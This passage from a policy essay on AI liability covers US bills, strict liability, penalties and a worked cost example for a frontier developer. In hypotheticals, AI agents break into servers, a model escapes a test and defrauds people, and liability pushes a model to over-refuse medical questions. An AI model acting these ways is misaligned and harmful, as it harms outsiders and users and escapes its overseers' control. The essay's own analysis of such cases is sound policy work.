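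Florida's consumer protection law excludes claims for personal injury and death, and the state's courts generally measure actual damages by how much less a product was worth than the seller promised. A subscriber might get back part of a $20 monthly fee, and someone who used the free version might get nothing. A family whose child died has to bring its own lawsuit. OpenAI already faces more than a dozen private suits.

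### The administration's reliance on existing law

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits like these to new rules. "The best way to guarantee safety is that the creators are liable," Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September, according to Stanciuc. President Trump has said the Justice Department should intervene if models get out of hand, Eastland reports. At the end of September, the White House announced that AI executives had signed a commitment to safety values, which Trump called "morally binding", according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). The Super Intelligence Force has since gone further, giving frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

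Courts have adapted old law to new products many times, which is a reasonable argument for trusting them with AI. UIC Law Library's *AI as a Product* describes *Garcia v. Character.AI*, in which a mother sued over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to her son's suicide. The court let her product liability claim proceed because the app could count as a product. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told senators at a September 30 hearing that state tort law and the federal ban on unfair and deceptive trade practices could hold AI companies to account, but he still urged Congress to adopt strict liability for developers.

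Existing federal law does little to penalize server break-ins by AI agents or compensate the victims. The main hacking statute lets victims sue for compensatory damages, but they would have to prove intent. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces the ban on unfair and deceptive practices, generally cannot fine a company for a first offence, only for breaking a specific rule or an earlier order.

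That leaves a gap between Bessent's principle and the policy. If creators should be liable for what they build, someone has to make them liable where current law does not, and several members of Congress are trying to do so.

### Bills that help victims sue

Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. Hawley compares an AI system to a defective toy car that injures a child (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Durbin Introduce Legislation Empowering Americans to Bring Liability Claims*, 2025). The bill would make a developer liable for careless design, inadequate warnings and breaking an express promise about its product (U.S. Senate, *AI LEAD Act*). The developer would also be strictly liable for harm from a product in an unreasonably dangerous condition.

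The bill defines harm to include financial loss, damaged reputation and emotional distress, so it would cover much of what the European directive leaves out. Claimants would have four years to sue from when they discovered, or should have discovered, both the harm and its cause. That would help a server owner who learns only years later that an AI agent broke in.

Two parts of the AI LEAD Act need work. Its section headings refer to harm to a "business or consumer", but the list of who may sue names attorneys general, individuals and classes of individuals. A hacked company might therefore be unable to sue over a harm the bill recognises. The bill also lets the US attorney general seek civil penalties without giving an amount or a formula. A court would have to decide the amount itself, and a developer could object that it had no notice of what it might owe.

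The bill addresses the judgment-proof problem in an unusual way, by letting the court hold the deployer (the business that uses the system) liable in place of an insolvent developer. A hospital could then owe its patients damages for a fault in a model it had no means of testing, and its right to reclaim the money from the developer would be worth little. Businesses would at least have a reason to check a developer's finances before buying from it.

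Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, short for Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct, is narrower. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers over harm from the developers' agents. Stanciuc adds that developers would be liable even if they took reasonable care. This is the strict liability that Ohm recommended, and it would help people who never bought anything from the developer, the victims whom product law serves worst. Liability would still be coupled, and developers would pay nothing extra to account for harms that nobody traces.

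Hawley and Senator Chris Murphy announced a bill on AI agents in late September. Graham (2026), in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, reports that the bill would make developers and operators criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents. Roll Call reports that developers would be liable for reckless design and users for reckless deployment, whereas Stanciuc describes the standard as failure to put reasonable limits on a model's hacking skills.

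Recklessness means ignoring a known and serious risk, so a developer that merely misconfigured a test might owe nothing under that standard. A victim who proved recklessness, however, would also have met the usual state requirement for punitive damages. A standard of reasonable limits would make more developers liable but would seldom lead to more than compensation.

### Bills that build a regulator

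Hashim and colleagues compare three broader bills that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models.

- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model.
- Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations without binding federal safety standards.
- The SAFE AI Act, a draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties.

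The SAFE AI Act comes closest among federal proposals to separating penalties from victim compensation. Jacobs promises civil penalties for violations (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), so a single incident could lead to a penalty paid to the state and a separate payment to the victim. The regulator's evaluators might also find harms that no victim had noticed, and the higher chance of detection can serve the same purpose as a damages multiplier. Hashim and colleagues think the bill's biggest problem is timing, because most of its measures would not start for 18 months.

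None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so California and New York could keep or raise their penalties. An earlier Senate draft, the Trump America AI Act of March 2026, combined a duty of care for developers with limits on certain state AI rules. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026) notes that even this draft may leave states substantial room to apply their general consumer protection laws.

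According to Hashim and colleagues, Maloy is the only Republican who has formally backed any of the three bills. Any bill that Congress does not pass before its current term ends in early January will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Strict liability for catastrophes

The Future of Life Institute's model bill treats frontier AI like blasting or storing explosives, activities for which the law has long imposed strict liability. The bill applies when a model causes at least 100 deaths, at least 500 serious injuries, significant disruption to critical infrastructure, or at least $1 billion of property damage. Victims could sue alone or as a class without proving a defect, and an attorney general could also seek civil penalties. A developer that published its model's weights, the numbers that let anyone run the model, would remain strictly liable for foreseeable catastrophes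 for five years.

Victims could collect their full loss from any developer in the chain. That developer would then have to recover the others' shares. This helps victims when one developer is insolvent. But the bill applies to the disasters most likely to bankrupt a developer, and the institute's summary does not mention compulsory insurance. Like the developer in Ramakrishnan's example, a company that could not pay for such a disaster would still spend too little on safety.

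Smaller harms would fall under a companion bill on product liability. The developer would count as the manufacturer of its model unless a third party had altered it substantially and unforeseeably (Future of Life Institute, 2026). Both bills would cancel contracts that shift a developer's liability onto its customers.

The catastrophe bill lets victims add up harm over any 12-month period, so many separate losses can reach the threshold together. Suppose a developer's agents do $1 million of property damage to each of 1,000 companies in a year. The total is $1 billion, and strict liability applies. If the companies trace only one loss in ten to the developer, they can prove only $100 million, and strict liability does not apply. The 100 companies that traced their losses would then have to prove a defect or carelessness, because the other 900 never found out who had harmed them.

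## How would each arrangement change a frontier developer's decisions?

A developer deciding whether to buy a safeguard compares its price with the payments the safeguard would save. The example below is invented and uses round numbers.

Each year the developer's model steers a million users to slightly worse deals, costing them $20 each, or $20 million in all. Its agents also break into 50 companies' servers. Each intrusion costs the victim $2 million, and only 5% of the victims trace it to the developer. There is also a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $500 billion disaster, and victims could collect at most the developer's $50 billion of assets. The total expected harm is $620 million a year.

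A safeguard costing $200 million a year would halve all three harms. It would prevent $310 million of expected harm, so society would be $110 million better off. The table shows what the developer would save each year by buying it, assuming strict liability.

| Harm | Expected harm prevented | Compensation only | With penalties added | With a disaster charge as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users' small losses | $10 million | $0 | $10 million | $10 million |
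| Intrusions | $50 million | $2.5 million | $50 million | $50 million |
| Disaster | $250 million | $25 million | $25 million | $250 million |
| Total saving | $310 million | $27.5 million | $85 million | $310 million |

If the developer pays only compensation, nobody sues over $20, and the few victims who trace an intrusion collect a total of $5 million a year. A disaster would cost the developer its $50 billion, an expected loss of $50 million a year. Halving these sums would save $27.5 million a year, so the developer won't spend $200 million to do so.

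If a public authority collects a penalty equal to the users' losses, and courts multiply the payment for each traced intrusion by 20, the developer bears the full cost of the two smaller harms. But the safeguard still saves it only $85 million.

The remaining gap is the $450 million of expected disaster loss that nobody could collect afterwards. If the state charges the developer for this loss every year, and lowers the charge to $225 million once the safeguard is in place, the safeguard saves $310 million and the developer buys it. A charge based only on computing power would not fall when the developer added the safeguard, so the saving would be only $85 million.

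The charge provides most of the developer's incentive here. Combined with ordinary compensation and no other penalties, it would make the safeguard worth $252.5 million to the developer, which is enough to justify adopting it. The multiplier matters more for narrower precautions. A $30 million tool that halved intrusions and had no other effect would prevent $50 million of harm, but without the multiplier it would save the developer only $2.5 million.

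### Hiding intrusions and paying their victims

The multiplier also makes it more profitable to hide intrusions. Halving the share that victims trace, from 5% to 2.5%, would save the developer $2.5 million a year under ordinary compensation and $50 million under the multiplier. Hiding intrusions would cut the value of the safeguard under the penalties from $85 million to $60 million.

A developer could achieve the same result by publishing its model's weights. Ramakrishnan points out that victims of a cyberattack will often struggle to show which open model the attacker used, whereas a developer that runs the model itself can log its use. Liability can therefore give developers a reason to choose the riskier kind of release.

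Besides offering discounts for self-reporting, lawmakers could make developers pay more when they don't report. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages, payable to the victim or the government, when a developer loses a lawsuit over an incident that it failed to discover and disclose. Similar damages could apply if it had not hired independent investigators. But the developer would pay them only if somebody traced the incident to it. If the chance of that is 5%, an extra $10 million in damages adds only $500,000 to the expected cost of an intrusion.

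If the victim receives the whole multiplied payment, a company that lost $2 million gets $40 million. A 5% chance of $40 million is worth $2 million, so companies recover their losses on average and have little reason to secure their servers. They also have a strong reason to search for intruders. If their searches doubled the traced share to 10%, the developer would pay $200 million a year for $100 million of harm at the same multiplier.

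If the victim instead receives $2 million, the state keeps $38 million from each traced case, or $95 million a year on average. That equals the total yearly losses of victims who never traced their intrusions, but the state could compensate them only if it found them. The disaster charge would raise $4.5 billion over ten years, about 1% of the shortfall after a disaster. It would deter the developer, but taxpayers would still have to compensate most of the victims.

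### Changing the assumptions

The regulator may misjudge how often victims trace intrusions. If it thinks they trace 10% and sets the multiplier at ten, the safeguard saves the developer $285 million with the disaster charge in place, so the developer still buys it. If the regulator thinks they trace 2.5% and sets the multiplier at 40, the safeguard saves the developer $360 million. The developer might then pay $350 million for a safeguard that prevents $310 million of harm. These errors change decisions only when a safeguard's cost is close to its benefit.

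A mistake about the probability of the disaster is more serious. If the state put it at 1 in 2,000, the charge would be $225 million and the safeguard would save $197.5 million, which is $2.5 million less than its price. Experts disagree about catastrophic risk by much more than a factor of two, so the decision depends on the least certain number in the example.

**Users who share the blame.** Suppose the developer's business customers could prevent 20 of the 50 intrusions by restricting what their agents may do, at a total cost of $5 million a year. If the developer pays for every intrusion, the customers have no reason to spend the money unless their contracts require it. If the customers are liable for those 20, their expected liability without a multiplier is only $2 million, so they still won't spend it. A multiplier of 20 raises that liability to $40 million, so they will. The developer's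 safeguard now prevents $290 million of harm and saves the developer the same amount, so it remains worth buying.

The safeguard and the payments for the remaining harm cost the developer $510 million a year. Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*), or about $68 billion a year at that pace. For a developer of that size, $510 million is 0.75% of revenue, so a foreign rival that faced no penalty and paid nothing would have a small price advantage.

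If a tenth of the developer's business moved to a rival without the safeguard, and the harm moved in proportion, total harm would be $341 million instead of $310 million. The safeguard would remain worthwhile until about 35% of the business had left. But the disaster risk might not move in proportion, because a rival gaining customers might also take more risks to get ahead. Weil accepts that liability alone cannot stop developers from moving to lenient countries. A treaty under which countries enforced one another's judgments would help, but Weil doubts it is feasible. A country can at least charge every developer that sells to its residents, wherever the developer trains its models.

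**A developer with few assets.** If a company with $500 million owned the same model, the safeguard would save it $2.75 million under compensation alone and about $60 million with the penalties. The disaster charge would be $499.5 million a year, so the company would have to close, find a richer owner or withdraw the model. That may be the right result for a model expected to cause $620 million of harm a year. The charge for a model with a hundredth of the disaster risk would be only about $5 million.

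Small developers are more likely to struggle with costs that don't shrink with the risk. A $200 million safeguard costs 0.3% of annual revenue for a company that earns $68 billion a year and 40% for one that earns $500 million. In *The Case for AI Liability*, Weil (2025) replies to Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas, who fears that a patchwork of state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. Weil objects that blocking state rules would leave a vacuum. Frazier's point about smaller developers is strongest for legal bills, which can be similar for large and small companies, and weakest for payments that depend on the harm.

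A developer's other debts can also reduce what victims collect. Rijo reports that Anthropic has $895.4 billion of compute commitments. If a developer with such commitments failed, its suppliers might claim some of its assets. In the invented case, $100 billion of suppliers' claims would cut the victims' compensation from $50 billion to about $42 billion. The developer would lose $50 billion either way, so its incentive to prevent the disaster would not change.

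### Should developers answer for their customers' misuse?

Ball accepts that a developer should probably be liable if its own model escapes from a test and defrauds people, but argues against liability for what customers do with a model. A phone company does not pay when a caller commits fraud, and Ball thinks AI will become as basic to the economy as phone service. Ball imagines a world where people have the minds of apes and someone finds a spring whose water gives human intelligence. Ball suggests that nobody would sell the water if the seller were liable for everything people then did with their intelligence.

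The comparison with phone companies is weaker for today's AI services, because a developer that runs its own model can refuse a request or cut off a customer. A phone company could not easily detect fraud in a conversation, whereas an AI agent carries out the intrusion itself. Ramakrishnan thinks some liability for foreseeable misuse is necessary, though judges may need to limit it. Ball also thinks it would be unjust for the police and taxpayers to have to deal with, say, 10,000 AI-assisted frauds a day while the developer had little duty to prevent them.

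Ball's practical objections are stronger. Plaintiffs tend to sue the richest company involved, so if a startup built a careless agent on Anthropic's model, Anthropic would be the obvious target. Judges and juries without technical knowledge would set the first standards, and one bad ruling could set American developers back months in their competition with China. Any liability rule would also come close to strict liability for developers that publish their weights, because keeping the weights private always allows more precautions. Ball adds that only about half the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims, compared with about 85% in the vaccine injury programme. At the tort rate, victims of intrusions in the invented case would receive about $2.5 million a year toward their $100 million in annual losses under compensation alone.

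AI Frontiers' *We're Not Ready for AI Liability* also argues that it is premature to rely mainly on tort law while social norms around AI are still forming. These are good reasons for an agency or a statute, rather than juries, to set the standards. They are much weaker reasons to charge developers less, because a public penalty with a published formula would be more predictable than a jury award.

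Under Ball's plan, developers could choose to join a private standards body that would audit them once a year, and reckless developers would lose their protection from lawsuits over misuse. If the government revoked a body's licence for negligence, every developer that relied on it would lose protection too, which would discourage developers from choosing the most lenient body.

In the hypothetical case, protection from every compensation claim would be worth only $55 million a year, so the developer would not buy a $200 million safeguard to get it. Some companies would pay more to avoid an unpredictable jury, but a voluntary scheme can require expensive safeguards only if developers have a lot to fear from staying out. Because Ball's protection would not cover penalties under other statutes, lawmakers could keep those penalties for all developers, including those that joined.

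In Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, Ball suggests that AI systems could negotiate a contract with each customer that divides the risks according to the task. A florist might get more generous terms than a hospital, and the developer would be shielded from tort claims. Such contracts could work well for the 20 intrusions that customers can prevent cheaply. One reader objected that the central question is what a careless developer owes an injured outsider who has no contract with it. Ball's contracts could include compensation for outsiders, but outsiders would not negotiate it, so lawmakers would have to set a minimum.

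### What negligence adds and leaves out

If a negligence standard clearly required the safeguard, a developer that bought it would owe nothing. With the public penalty and the multiplier, but no disaster charge, skipping it would cost an expected $170 million a year, twice the saving under strict liability. The developer would still be $30 million better off without it. It would buy the safeguard under negligence if it had more than $80 billion in assets, compared with more than $280 billion under strict liability. This supports Ramakrishnan's claim that negligence works better when a disaster could bankrupt the developer, provided the law clearly requires the right safeguard.

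Ordinary negligence law would not help the million users, even if suing were free, because it rarely covers purely financial losses. Ramakrishnan wants courts to extend it to AI conduct that would be a crime or an intentional wrong if a person did it, such as fraud. Steering shoppers to slightly worse deals might not qualify. Ramakrishnan would also let a jury find a developer negligent based on a clear malfunction alone, without expert testimony. That would make the traced intrusions cheaper to litigate, which matters because many independent experts used to work for the developers or depend on them for access.

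Tech Policy Press' *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way* proposes applying the strict liability that American law reserves for unusually dangerous activities. Ramakrishnan replies that courts generally apply it to people who use dangerous things, not to those who sell them, and that common activities do not qualify. As more companies build models with hacking skills, releasing one will look less unusual. Lawmakers could write a different rule, but they would have to decide which skills it covered, and some, such as finding flaws in simple code, help programmers far more often than they help criminals.

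Neither rule deals well with a developer that has already caused a disaster. In the invented case, the developer would face $500 billion of claims with $50 billion of assets, so its owners would have almost nothing left to lose. They might rush out a risky new model if it had even a 5% chance of making the company rich enough to survive. A disaster charge would not stop them, because they would expect the company to fail and be unable to pay it. The government would need the power to halt the release.

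Ramakrishnan's position has shifted for related reasons. In 2024 Ramakrishnan called tort law the best way to regulate AI, while the most dangerous capabilities had yet to appear. The 2026 article argues that these capabilities are now emerging, and that independent inspectors must be able to check developers before anyone is harmed.

### Delayed releases and lost benefits

A penalty equal to the harm can delay a release too long, because developers don't collect all the benefits of their models. Suppose another month of testing would prevent $700 million of expected harm. The delay would cost the developer $300 million in profit and its users $600 million in benefits beyond what they pay. Society would lose $900 million to save $700 million, so the developer should release now. But if it has to pay for all the harm, it will wait, because it would give up $300 million in profit to avoid $700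 million in expected penalties.

The same problem affects answers to everyday questions. Ramakrishnan's example is a question about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer is liable whenever somebody uses the answer for self-harm, it will make the model refuse too often. Under negligence, a court can consider the people the answer helps.

Weil proposes subsidizing the benefits directly, which works better for a vaccine project than for a chatbot's medical answers, because no agency could subsidize each useful answer separately.

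Competition can instead lead a developer to release too early. Suppose the month's delay again costs the developer $300 million, but $250 million of that goes to a rival whose equally good model has already passed the tests. Users lose only $50 million because they can switch. Society's net loss is $100 million, so testing that prevents $200 million of harm is worth the delay. A developer that has to pay for the harm would still release early, because doing so saves $300 million in profit and adds only $200 million in expected payments. If the law required every developer to finish the tests, none could win customers by skipping them.

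### Can fines move companies this large?

At Anthropic's third-quarter pace, the $1 million maximum fine under California's SB 53 equals about eight minutes of revenue. But whether a fine deters depends on what the company gains by breaking the rule rather than on its revenue. In the invented case, with compensation only, skipping the safeguard saves the developer $172.5 million a year. If the law required the safeguard and inspectors caught half of all violations, a fine just above $345 million would make skipping it unprofitable, whether the company's revenue was $5 billion or $500 billion.

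SB 53's maximum penalty is less than a three-hundredth of that. The EU's ceiling of 3% of worldwide turnover would be about $2 billion for a company with $68 billion in revenue. That would be enough even if inspectors caught only one violation in ten, provided the Commission was willing to fine close to the maximum.

Release dates may be harder to influence than spending on safeguards. If a new model would raise Anthropic's revenue by 5%, each month of delay would cost the company about $280 million in sales. A fine based on the cost of a skipped test would be far too small to make the company wait.

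Large companies may also respond less to rare disasters than the example assumes. Ball argues that managers tend to ignore such extreme losses, so liability only weakly encourages them to prevent catastrophes. A charge that the finance department had to pay every year would be harder to ignore.

A large company does not necessarily have money to spare. Anthropic's growth slowed and its costs jumped in the third quarter (Nolan, 2026). Rijo reports that its operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter became a loss of $567 million in the third. The invented developer would spend $510 million a year on the safeguard and the remaining harm, and a quarter of that would have made Anthropic's third-quarter loss about 22% larger. Investors would probably notice the difference even if customers did not.
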